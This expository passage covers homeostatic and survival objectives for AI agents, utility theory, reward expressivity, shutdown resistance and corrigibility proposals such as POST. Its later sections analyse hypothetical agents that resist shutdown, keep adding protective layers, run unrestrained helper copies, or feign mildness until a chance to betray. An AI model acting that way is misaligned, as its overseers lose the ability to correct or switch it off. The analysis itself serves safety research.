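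The Partner's death ends the run for both agents, but the reward gives the Possessor no selfish reason to prevent it. The Possessor loses a point when its energy drops, and when it eats, it gets the point back one step later and slightly discounted. Continuing the run therefore has a slightly negative value, so the Possessor loses nothing if the run ends early. An agent with a survival objective, receiving 1 point for every step, would lose all its future points if the Partner died. It could keep both agents alive by eating and passing food on alternate steps, and should learn to share without any empathy. It would also stop sharing if the rules changed so that it could outlive the Partner. Yoshida and Man conclude that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis in order to help. Their results support this for rewards based on falls in drive, but they didn't test a reward for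 staying alive.

Two more simulations let agents move. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from the far end of a line and carry it to a trapped Partner. In the other, two agents moved freely around a field, and either could become immobile through hunger or a random injury. An immobile agent slowly starved unless the other brought it food. Agents again helped only when their own drive included the partner's deficit. In one recorded sequence, an agent brought food back to its immobile partner, which then started moving again.

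Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these results to support their own account, as a case of the self expanding to include another. But the experimenters wrote the partner into the drive before training began, so the agents' selves didn't expand through experience. In the field, agents without the extra term didn't learn to help, even though each might later have needed rescuing, and that kind of mutual dependence should encourage care. This suggests that shared vulnerability isn't enough by itself, though it isn't a fair test of empowerment, since the agents weren't maximising it. The experimenters also chose the 0.5 in the formula, and with −0.5 the same method would produce an agent that benefits when its partner goes hungry.

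### Persistence without an objective

Yoshida and Man's agents had a hand-written drive. Shkolnikov tried to do without one in the virtual dish. There, a controller's clock runs twenty times more slowly near food, and mutated copies of the survivors replace controllers that expire. Each experiment ran 2,048 parallel lineages for 100 controller lifetimes and used three independent random starts.

The body also received a weak built-in push towards an estimated position of the food. So the dish contained one goal that a designer had specified, though the controllers received no information about it.

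In the first world, the estimate was good enough to bring the body close to the food. Selection produced the unintended backward push in this world. It worked because, combined with the built-in push, it slowed the body until it could no longer turn. A hand-built controller that steered using its sensors did better, so selection had found an easy strategy but missed a better one.

Shkolnikov then designed the second world so that the estimate was out of date and a constant push wouldn't be enough. The initial populations spent 3.4% of their time near the food. After selection, all three populations used the local food signal and outperformed a hand-built sensing controller, which spent 67.4% of its time near the food, by margins ranging from slight to clear. When a controller's lifetime didn't depend on food, the populations did worse than the best constant push.

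In the third world, the experiment reversed the left and right of the food signal halfway through, so that a controller following it would steer away from the food. Populations that had stopped evolving fell below 1% of their time near the food. Those that continued to mutate, and could inherit the size of their mutations, recovered to more than 40.5% in all three runs. Populations with a fixed mutation size were less reliable. One fixed size failed every time, and another reached 44%, 53% and 5%. A separate test moved the food to a different source:

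| Population | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still evolving | 80.2% | 54.0% | 71.5% |
| Frozen | 43.3% | 17.3% | 19.8% |

Controllers that steered the wrong way in these tests ran out of time sooner and left fewer copies, but no single controller learned anything. Ashby's homeostat also tried one arrangement after another until one lasted, but each failure put its only body at risk. In the dish, most controllers could fail without harming the body or ending the population.

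Shkolnikov's concession that persistence is a fitness criterion for the population can be made exact. If a controller spends a fraction f of its time near food, its lifetime, compared with that of a controller that never goes near food, is

1 / (1 − 0.95f)

At 40% this comes to 1.6, and at 85% it comes to 5.2. A controller that lives longer has more chances to be copied. An engineer could calculate this number for every controller and breed from the highest scorers, as in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, and would expect similar behaviour. The objective is in the rule that decides when to replace a controller. When the first world produced the wrong strategy, Shkolnikov changed the world but not the rule.

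The controllers don't maintain themselves in Maturana and Varela's sense either. The simulation copies them, the body survives whenever a controller is replaced, and food slows a clock but doesn't become part of the controllers or the body. Shkolnikov applies "agency" only to the continuing combination of population and body, and says the experiment doesn't demonstrate that any individual controller preserves itself.

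The paper's larger proposal is to attach a drive of this kind, an "artificial id", to a language model. The id would influence whether the agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing, and the language model would work out how to do it. Shkolnikov takes the name from Freud but uses it only for this division of labour. Nobody has tested the combination. Its builders would have to decide which consequences, such as a user's approval, a finished task or money in an account, help a pattern of behaviour to persist.

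## Whether these objectives are utility functions after all

An engineer can calculate a score for every controller in Shkolnikov's dish, although no controller contains one. The claim that an agent has a utility function can therefore be descriptive, meaning that the agent behaves as if it were maximising some function, or mechanistic, meaning that it calculates a score for each of its options and chooses the highest.

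### Description and mechanism

Suppose two charging robots run different programs. One follows a rule: if its charge is below twice its distance from cell 0 plus 5, it walks to cell 0 and charges there, and otherwise it delivers parcels. The other has a map, and before each step it predicts how long it would keep running after each possible action and chooses one that gives it the longest life. Both robots survive for ever, so "it maximises its lifespan" describes them equally well.

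Now an engineer moves the charger to cell 30 and updates the map. When their batteries run low, the robot with the map goes to cell 30, but the robot with the rule goes to cell 0 and stops there with a flat battery. The description fitted both robots before the charger moved, but only the robot with the map contained anything that corresponded to it.

Some homeostatic agents choose their actions by maximising. The agents that Laurencon and colleagues trained usually take the action with the best estimate of future drive. Ashby's homeostat doesn't maximise, because it searches at random. The robot parked at its charger doesn't either, because although its charge and temperature follow the slope of a function, no part of the robot calculates that function.

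### Scoring survival

As statements of what to aim for, set points, limits and survival all have utility functions. Suppose an engineer reads the robot's battery once an hour for three hours, and the robot's set point is 70:

| Readings | Minus squared deviation | Hours running | Inside the limits throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 90, 90, 90 | −1,200 | 3 | 1 |
| 40, 10, 0 | −9,400 | 2 | 0 |

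Each column gives every outcome a number, and an agent can maximise the expected value of that number. In the last column the number is always 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of a 1, and an agent that maximises it is maximising its chance of staying within its limits.

The three functions also lead to different choices. Suppose the robot must choose between staying at 90 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the top row and a 10% chance of the bottom row. Under squared deviation, the gamble scores −940 and staying scores −1,200, so the set-point agent accepts a 10% chance of running flat to avoid being overcharged. Under the other two functions, the gamble scores 2.9 and 0.9, while staying scores 3 and 1, so those agents stay at 90.

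### A utility function for any behaviour

A utility function can be written for any behaviour at all. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has used this point, and Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, explains it with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The function gives the creature 1 point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway, and 0 otherwise. No other behaviour can score higher, so the creature maximises this function perfectly.

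The trick works because the function scores histories (everything the agent has observed and done so far) instead of the world's final state. For the robot, an engineer would use its program to look up what it does after each history and award a point for doing that. With three actions, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten actions, and the engineer can score them only by consulting the program. The resulting function therefore predicts nothing that the engineer couldn't already work out from the program. By contrast, "minus the squared distance from 70" fits on one line and predicts what a set-point agent will do with a charger it has never seen.

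Some utility function fits any behaviour, so "this agent has no utility function" is false if it means that no function describes what the agent does. For the same reason, the existence of such a function is no evidence that an agent wants anything or will resist anyone. Shah concludes that behaviour which maximises some utility function need not be directed at a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. Training may provide that connection, because if trainers score agents by their results, they will tend to weed out agents that twitch or walk in circles. This reason to expect goals comes from how people build agents rather than from the mathematics of utility.

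### The axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences over lotteries (outcomes with known probabilities) if and only if those preferences satisfy four conditions.

1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
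3. **Independence.** An agent that prefers A to B still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent can satisfy all four without ever having calculated a utility.

An animal that caps its average risk of death violates Independence, as Hamidi and Deacon's objection to single-number rewards showed. An absolute limit on risk also violates Continuity. Suppose a robot accepts no risk of destruction and, among safe options, prefers more deliveries. It prefers ten safe deliveries to none, and no deliveries to destruction. Continuity requires the robot to be indifferent between making no deliveries and some gamble between ten deliveries and destruction. But it rejects every such gamble, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of destruction, so no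 ordinary utility function can represent its preferences.

This makes the viability kernel, when used as a filter on a delivery score, one of the few survival proposals that actually depart from expected utility. In practice the departure can be small. If the smallest risk the robot ever faces is 1 in 1,000, and it can make at most ten deliveries, a penalty of 10,000 for destruction produces the same choices as the filter. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that limits on averages can violate Continuity too. They also cite Melvin Hausner, who in 1953 dropped the axiom and obtained utilities with several dimensions instead of one.

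### Money pumps

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent which breaks them will lose things it values. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple. A trader sells it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. The agent has its apple back but is three pennies poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

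One fixed utility function can account for an agent whose needs change, because its need is part of each outcome. When the agent is hungry, it trades a litre of water for a meal. A few hours later it is thirsty and trades a meal for a litre of water. It doesn't have the same problem, because it ate after the first trade and drank after the second, so it hasn't returned to where it started. The AI Impacts article makes a similar point about airlines. A passenger who pays to fly out and pays again to fly home ends up in the same place with less money, but doesn't feel cheated, because they wanted the trip.

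The agent with food and water can be exploited if it ignores needs it could have predicted. Suppose it has 10 units of each, and each day needs 1 unit of food at noon and 1 of water in the evening. Without trading, its supplies last ten days. A trader now offers to swap either for the other, keeping a tenth of what the agent hands over. At noon the agent cares only about food, so it swaps all its water for 9 units of food and eats 1, which leaves 18. By evening it cares only about water, so it swaps the 18 units of food for 16.2 of water and drinks 1. If this continues, it won't have enough for a meal on the sixth day. An agent that considered at noon that it would be thirsty later would refuse the trade.

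The agent would also be exploitable if it paid to swap water for food and then paid to swap back while its hunger and thirst stayed the same. A trader can also exploit it by changing its needs, perhaps by turning up the heating to make it thirsty. This doesn't show that its preferences are inconsistent, since the same trick would work on anyone who gets thirsty in the heat.

The money-pump argument has less force against an agent that only has to stay within limits, because the argument depends on the trader's fees taking away something the agent values. Suppose a robot beside a reliable charger holds 90 units of energy. If its objective is only to keep running, it can lose 50 units in pointless trades and be no worse off by its own standard. If its objective is to stay at a set point of 70, losing 20 units would leave it better off. But if the robot can't recharge, every fee makes it run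 out sooner, and it has as much reason as any maximiser to avoid a series of trades that only brings it back to where it started.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the axiom that an agent with several needs might most naturally break. Suppose the robot has a target charge of 70 and a target temperature of 40 degrees, and its designer never chose an exchange rate between them. It prefers one state to another only if the state is closer to at least one target and no further from the other. Compare these states:

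| State | Charge | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 45 |
| A, slightly improved | 61 | 50 |
| A, slightly worsened | 59 | 50 |

A has the better charge and B has the better temperature, so the robot prefers neither. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a test for distinguishing this from indifference. An indifferent agent would prefer whichever option was made slightly better. The robot still has no preference when A's charge improves slightly, because A still has the worse temperature. The essay calls this a preferential gap and illustrates it with someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, even when a dollar comes with the egg.

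Weighting the deviations would close the gap. If the designer gives squared deviations in charge a weight of 1 and those in temperature a weight of 4, A and B both score −500, and the robot is indifferent between them. The extra unit of charge raises the improved A to −481, so the robot prefers it to B.

A trader can try to pump the robot without weights. The robot starts in state A, and the trader offers a swap to B. The robot doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. The trader then offers the slightly worsened A, and since the robot doesn't prefer B to that, it may accept again and end up with less charge than it started with. But its preferences never required it to accept either swap. The essay recommends a policy that blocks the pump: never choose anything worse than an option already turned down. The robot has to remember that it gave up A, and it then refuses the worsened version and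 keeps B. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance what trades are coming, the policy will never make it act against them.

This matters for a well-known argument that advanced AI agents will be utility maximisers. The argument is that an agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have chosen, and that advanced agents won't do this. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that nobody has proved that such agents will choose such strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention such strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that inconsistent beliefs lead to bets that are certain to lose, don't restrict preferences. The complete class theorem does concern such strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The philosopher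 Johan Gustafsson has published money pumps for all four axioms of expected utility theory, but those for the three axioms other than completeness depend on completeness.

Some theorists reply that an agent which sticks to such a policy gradually fills in the gaps in its preferences and ends up acting like a maximiser. Once the robot has given up A, it does treat B as better than the worsened A. But a robot that had never held A could still choose either, so the gap closes only for robots with that history. The essay seems right that no theorem requires an agent to have complete preferences. A designer may still want them, because the choice between cooling the motors and filling the battery has to be made somehow, and without an exchange rate between the two, the robot's preferences don't settle it.

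### What a reward can express

Reinforcement learning makes a stronger assumption than decision theory. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. The hypothesis therefore requires a goal to break down into separate steps, as well as to be expressible as maximising an expectation. The reward is usually also "Markov", which means that it depends only on the agent's latest situation and action and not on its earlier history.

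In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks. This holds for each of the three ways they considered for a designer to state a task: as a set of acceptable behaviours, as a ranking of behaviours, or as a ranking of whole sequences of states and actions. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

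A smaller example shows why. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms in turn, for ever, and the designer wants it to turn right in one of them and left in the other. Write R1 and L1 for the rewards for turning right and left in room 1, and R2 and L2 for those in room 2. Both acceptable behaviours must earn the highest possible total:

R1 + L2 = L1 + R2 = best

Adding the two totals together and regrouping gives

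(R1 + R2) + (L1 + L2) = 2 × best

Neither bracket can exceed the maximum, so both must equal it. Turning right in both rooms, or left in both, therefore earns just as much as the behaviour the designer wanted. Discounting doesn't change this, because the robot visits each room at the same times whatever it does.

Such tasks are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in environments that mostly had four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. This happened more often when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. The paper also gives efficient procedures that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both, so a designer who is unsure where the agent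 will operate may be unable to write one.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to exist. The four axioms are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. The reward for a step is then the utility of the history with that step minus its utility without it. Rewarding a fall in drive has the same form, with minus the drive as the utility. To make the reward depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. Suppose the same step comes before two different continuations. The step may reduce the difference in value between continuations, and must reduce it by the same proportion for every pair, but it can't reverse which is better. In symbols,

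utility of (step, then continuation) = reward for the step + g × utility of the continuation

where g lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on the step.

Homeostasis seems to break this rule, but it can fit if the robot's observations include its battery gauge. The robot does better to charge than to wait after a long walk, and better to wait after an hour at the charger, so its earlier steps reverse the preference. With the gauge included, "charge at 40" and "charge at 70" are different events, and each can have its own reward. The gauge records the part of the history that matters. This wouldn't work for a robot that had no gauge or whose reward ignored it. Memory can solve the problem of the two rooms in a similar way, since a robot that remembers its last turn can receive a reward for making the opposite one.

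Some of what a designer might want can't be expressed as a reward. Two robots that would act differently only in an emergency that never happens have identical histories, so no reward can distinguish them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the paper that Hamidi and Deacon build on, observes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must also give up goals with options that can't be compared, such as the robot's charge and temperature when neither is weighted against the other.

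Several rewards together can express more goals than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of behaviours that don't involve chance, some combination of rewards can pick out that set. In the two rooms, the designer could count right turns and left turns separately and require each to make up at least half of the total. If the robot never turns at random, only the two acceptable behaviours meet both requirements. This resembles keeping several essential variables within range. But Bowling and colleagues point out that goals of this kind violate at least one of the axioms.

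### Planning without reward

Thomas Ringstrom's proposed Self-Preserving Agent uses no reward signal. It keeps a separate model of each internal quantity, such as energy or hydration, alongside its model of the world. For any plan, it calculates where it will end up, when, and what state each quantity will be in by then. It can't escape some internal states, such as an empty battery. The agent chooses the goals that most increase its empowerment, which keeps it away from those states.

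Ringstrom claims that modelling a quantity directly has the advantage that the model can include the quantity's limits. In some video games, a player can't carry more than 999 coins. A model of the purse stops at 999, while a total of rewards for collecting coins would keep rising. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can also take the limit into account if the designer includes the purse in its state and makes the reward depend on it, just as a homeostatic agent's reward depends on the state of its body. The more distinctive benefit is that the model can be reused for other tasks. If the robot knows that a trip to cell 20 and back uses 80 units, it can apply that to deliveries, inspections or a search for a second charger. A learned estimate of future reward combines the trip's effects into one number, which may be useless once the reward changes.

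The agent has no reward, but it scores each plan by the gain in empowerment and prefers the plan with the highest score. That makes it a maximiser by the standard of mechanism. However, the score comes from the agent's model of what it can reach, and no designer had to decide how much a full battery is worth.

### What difference remains

A utility function can take almost any form, so the useful comparison is between particular functions. They differ most visibly in shape, which determines whether the agent always gains from having more of a resource, aims for one level, or only has to avoid running out. A designer can get any of these behaviors by writing the right formula.

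The shape of an objective doesn't determine how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the charger's cable will fail in a year, and replacing it would take the robot away from the charger for a day and lower its charge to 30. The robot will leave the cable alone if it minimises its squared deviation over the next week, but if it plans over ten years, it will replace the cable and may start to collect spares. With a long enough horizon, keeping a variable steady can become something to maximise.

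The remaining difference is where the numbers come from. The formal results don't favor either source, since Bowling and colleagues apply much the same axioms to an agent's own goals and to its designer's goals for it. But the source affects what happens when circumstances change. Suppose an engineer fits the robot with a new battery that wears out quickly above 50 units. If the designer set the target at 70, the robot will keep charging to 70 and ruin the battery. If the robot learned its target from its own past readings, it will do the same until it has collected enough new ones, and perhaps forever, since its own charging keeps producing readings near 70. If it predicts how each charge level will affect its working life, it can lower its target as soon as it learns about the new battery, but only because someone, or some process of selection, made a long working life its aim.

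## Unlimited pursuit of safety and resistance to shutdown

A robot can reach a charge of 70 in a few steps, but staying near 70 for years is much harder because the charger might fail, the building might lose power, or someone might unplug the cable. A robot that tries to increase its chance of staying within its limits will always find something else to guard against.

### How a bounded target becomes an unbounded task

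Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its range at each step. Its chance of lasting 1,000 steps is then 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or 36.8%. Suppose also that the robot can add layers of protection, such as a spare battery or a second charger, and that each layer cuts the risk to a tenth of what it was:

| Layers | Risk per step | Chance of lasting 1,000 steps | Gain from the latest layer |
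|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 36.8% | |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 90.5% | 53.7 points |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 99.0% | 8.5 points |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 0.0000001 | 99.99% | 0.09 points |

Each layer helps less than the one before it, but still helps. If survival is the robot's only objective, it will keep adding layers as long as it can. A longer horizon also makes the later layers valuable again. Over a million steps, a robot with two layers has a 0.005% chance of surviving, and a third layer raises that to 36.8%.

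Set-point agents have the same incentive. A robot at exactly its set point of 70 has no deviation to correct, but if there is a 1% chance that a power cut will drain 40 units at the next step, its expected squared deviation is 16. A spare battery that reduced the chance to 0.1% would lower the expected squared deviation to 1.6.

To make the robot stop, the designer can charge it for protection:

score = W × (chance of lasting 1,000 steps) − C × (number of layers)

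With W at 100 and C at 1, the second layer is worth 8.5 points and the third only 0.9, so the robot stops after two. If W is a million, it stops after six. Homeostasis doesn't determine W or C, so someone has to choose them. The stopping point also depends on the robot's abilities. If it learns to build layers more efficiently and C falls to 0.01, it will build four with W still at 100. C discourages the robot only from using up things that the designer remembered to count. If C measures only energy, barricading the corridor to protect the charger may add almost nothing to it.

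### Predictable partners or disguised maximisers

In an online debate about whether capable agents tend to become single-minded, one contributor preferred homeostatic agents because people can tell when they are dangerous. A thirsty agent may turn on anyone who keeps it from water, but it has no reason to once it has drunk. A paperclip maximiser might cooperate for decades and then betray its partner because it forecasts a 0.01% advantage from doing so. Businesses already cope with ordinary self-interest by keeping accounts and locking doors. Someone whose only aim was to maximise the number of sand crabs in North America would be much harder to deal with, since predicting their next move might require detailed knowledge of sand crab ecology.

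A critic asked whether a homeostatic agent would respond to a disturbance by also trying to make future ones less likely. The critic argued that an agent that does this is really a maximiser, while one that only corrects the latest disturbance is probably weak, because powerful agents are those that can bring distant parts of the world into some target state. The critic accepted that someone could deliberately design a very capable agent with short-sighted goals, but doubted that crude selection or training would produce one.

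The contributor proposed a middle course, in which an agent acts when it predicts that a variable will leave its range and stops when the prediction is acceptable again. Such an agent reduces a risk that is too high without trying to minimise it, and it has other drives to attend to. The contributor also rejected the critic's account of power, arguing that evolution has transformed the planet without aiming at any particular state. The contributor's everyday examples of homeostatic partners were a landlord, who wants rent to pay for things like food and status, and political leaders, who need to beat the opposition but don't need every last vote. The critic thought that people pursue money, power and security quite relentlessly, and that those who don't tend to achieve little. The contributor conceded that some corporations never seem to have enough.

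A robot's pursuit of safety can have a limit. If the robot tolerates a 1% chance of leaving its range within 1,000 steps, it will stop after two layers of protection, but it needs five to have the same 99% chance of lasting a million steps. Looking further ahead also makes its behavior harder to predict. A robot that plans for the next hour will come into conflict only with someone who blocks the charger when its battery is low, while one that plans for the next ten years may act today against anyone who might want the charger later.

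Other participants pointed out that the agent's predictability would help its enemies, who could manipulate whatever it was trying to keep steady. The contributor replied that a maximiser with a mistaken picture of the world can be manipulated too. Another objection was that a maximiser could imitate a homeostatic agent until it saw a rare opportunity to gain by betrayal. The contributor expected training to reward such betrayals too rarely for the agent to become good at them. That is more reassuring about agents that rely on practised habits than about agents that can work out new plans.

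One participant expected the most persistent agents to be those that try hardest to survive. The contributor agreed and saw no reason why such agents would need a further goal, such as making paperclips. But an agent that wants only to survive will always gain from another layer of protection.

### A mild agent with a strong helper

Another objection raised to Pihlakas's homeostatic agents is that a lazy agent could run a copy of itself that isn't lazy. An AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, but also prefers to think and act as little as possible, wouldn't build a fortress around the bin to guard against an unlikely theft. But it could rent a server and run a copy of its program with the laziness removed. The copy would keep working to raise the chance of having 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Giving the AI other needs wouldn't prevent this, because it could meet them while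 the copy built the fortress.

Pihlakas replied that homeostasis is one of several properties a safe agent needs, and that he never claimed it was enough by itself. He said making the copy does have a downside for the agent, which is responsible for what the copy does. He argued that a well-made helper would also have many objectives, would see diminishing returns in building walls, and would take account of the other things its maker was trying to keep in balance. He added that someone who orders 100 paperclips usually means to collect them, so the AI doesn't need to keep the number at 100 forever.

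His point about paperclips is good, because a designer can often replace "keep this true" with "do this once". The rest of the reply assumes the agent has a reason to build its helper well. Responsibility restrains an agent only if its objective includes the consequences of being held responsible. Diminishing returns don't restrain it enough either, since the gains diminish in every column of the table above. The robot with W at 100 and C at 1 stops at two layers because a third would take more points than it adds. If starting a helper took 0.1 points and the helper's work took no more, the robot would start one, because going from two layers to six would add 0.99 points. To prevent this, the designer would have to deduct points for the helpers' work as if the robot had done it, and would first have to define what counts as a helper.

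### Aiming for enough

Designers can also limit an agent by changing how it chooses among its options. Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan that gives it at least a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 steps, and one layer of protection is enough. It has no reason to build twenty layers, but its rule allows both the extra layers and a helper that would build them.

A quantiliser begins with a list of actions that a trusted person might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top portion, say the best tenth. Suppose one in a thousand of the plans on the list involves locking everyone out of the building, and these plans score highest. A maximiser would always choose one of them, while the quantiliser does so 1% of the time. No action can become more than ten times as likely as it was on the original list. But over a hundred independent choices, the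 quantiliser's chance of locking everyone out at least once rises to 63%. It also inherits any bad habits common among the people on whom the designer based the list.

Aspiration-based agents try to make the average result equal a target. In one example, an agent goes to a market to buy either one or two packs of three apples. If it takes the bus, it has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes, so it will average 2 apples if it always buys one pack and 4 if it always buys two. A target of 3 is halfway between these averages, so if the agent reaches the market, it aims halfway between 3 and 6 apples by tossing a coin to choose between one pack and two. It then brings home an average of 4.5 apples when the bus is on time and none when it is late, which gives an overall average of 3. The method's developers proved that rescaling the target in this way always gives the right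 average, as long as the target is achievable and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions.

Walking to the market always works, so walking there and buying one pack also gives an average of 3, with no variation. Usually many plans meet such a target, so the designer can add rules for choosing a safe one. These rules are essential because extreme outcomes can average out to the target. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate could get the right average temperature by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The developers suggest favouring plans that change little or give steady results.

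An exact target removes the incentive to overshoot, so a helper that kept pushing the result higher would make the agent miss. But exact targets work better for quantities like apples than for safety. A robot told to make its chance of survival exactly 95% would have to give up some of its protection if that chance rose to 99%. A target range avoids this if it includes every acceptable level of safety. The developers also want people to write the decision rule by hand, separately from whatever the agent learns about the world, which rules out agents in which a single trained neural network does everything.

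### Survival as a means and as an end

A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't deliver anything while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and continued operation, because these would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. A survival objective makes survival a final goal rather than only a means to other goals.

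The two motives can lead to different choices. Suppose the robot would deliver 40 more parcels, but its owner wants to replace it with a newer robot that would deliver 60. If the robot cares only about how many parcels get delivered, it will let its owner switch it off, but if it cares about its own survival, it will resist.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much the instrumental convergence thesis proves. An agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for human wishes. Continued operation might help with some of them and conflict with others, so the thesis alone doesn't predict what the agent will do. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can also change an agent's beliefs, by giving it evidence that continuing might do serious harm.

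The mathematical versions of the argument rely on assumptions about which goals agents are likely to have. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent in a situation it never met in training, and assume it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. The agent can shut down permanently or go to a state it can keep returning to. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the other state gives a new function that fits the training equally well. Under the new function, shutting down is no longer best if the agent discounts the future only slightly. The more states this swap works for, the less likely the agent is to choose to shut down.

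Thorstad objects that agents don't learn like this. A person who has learned not to steal a garden snake doesn't need a separate lesson about albino snakes, and modern AI systems also apply what they learn to similar cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier results by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how the agent will behave with its actual values.

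These criticisms don't apply to an agent whose designer has made survival its only objective. The designer has chosen a goal that favours staying on, so nobody has to estimate how many possible goals do. The agent also has no goal of respecting human wishes to weigh against survival. Adding other goals might help, but the designer would then need to decide how much weight to give them.

### Whether homeostatic agents are easy to switch off

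Pihlakas argues that homeostatic agents are naturally easy to interrupt, unlike simple maximisers, which treat shutdown as a threat to their one goal. A small calculation shows that this depends on how the designer scores being off. Suppose a faulty charger holds the robot's charge at 75, five units above its set point, and its owner offers to switch it off for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady score is worth ten times its size:

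| What the designer scores at each step | Value of staying on | Value of being off | What the robot wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus squared deviation, with 0 once it is off | −250 | 0 | To be switched off |
| Minus squared deviation, with the battery flat once it is off | −250 | −49,000 | To stay on |
| The fall in squared deviation, with 0 once it is off | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 1 point for running | 10 | 0 | To stay on |

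All but the last row use the same set point. The result in the first row comes from Martin and colleagues (2016), and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a general version of it. An agent that understands its environment will seek shutdown immediately if its rewards are always negative before shutdown and zero afterwards. Such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, because it switches itself off instead of working.

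The third row comes closest to what Pihlakas wants, but the robot is indifferent to being switched off only because its charge isn't changing. If the charger worked and the robot's charge were 40, filling up would earn it a discounted total of 851 points, and it would lose them all if its owner switched it off first. A robot like this is harder to interrupt the more urgent its needs are. A fault that stops it from meeting those needs may also make its owner want to switch it off.

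The designer of the robot in the first row could try to balance the two values by scoring shutdown at −250. The robot would then be indifferent between staying on and shutting down at a charge of 75. But if its charge settled at 74, staying on would be worth −160, so it would prefer to stay on. At 76, staying on would be worth −360, so it would prefer to shut down.

### No preference about when to stop

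Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He has proved that, under fairly standard conditions, an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without it, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. Exact indifference between the two would avoid both problems, but almost any change destroys that indifference, as in the robot example.

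Thornley's solution, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), is to leave gaps in the agent's preferences. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. If shutdown comes at noon either way, a robot that satisfies POST prefers delivering five parcels to delivering three. But it has no preference between delivering five before a noon shutdown and fifty before an evening shutdown, and it would still have none if the fifty became one or a thousand. When offered a direct choice between trajectories of different lengths, it chooses at random.

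One worry is that the robot would then choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that, outside the laboratory, no action makes any particular length impossible. Resisting only makes a late shutdown more likely and an early one less likely. Given some further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, the robot compares its options separately for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose resisting takes time in which the robot could have delivered one parcel:

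| Action | Parcels if shut down at noon | Parcels if shut down in the evening | Chance of a noon shutdown | Average parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 30 | 90% | 12 |
| Resist | 9 | 29 | 10% | 27 |

A robot that maximises its average resists shutdown, because resisting averages 27 and allowing shutdown averages 12. The POST robot compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It allows shutdown, because that gives it 10 rather than 9 in one case and 30 rather than 29 in the other. It behaves like a person who is convinced that nothing they do can change the date of their death. Such a person would still save and plan, but wouldn't pay to live longer.

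Thornley and several colleagues have trained simple agents this way. The agents receive less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and can't see or remember which lengths they chose before, so they do best by choosing at random. Thorstad describes the latest of these experiments, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in 2026, in which agents move around a small grid collecting coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. After training, they chose each game length almost equally often and collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

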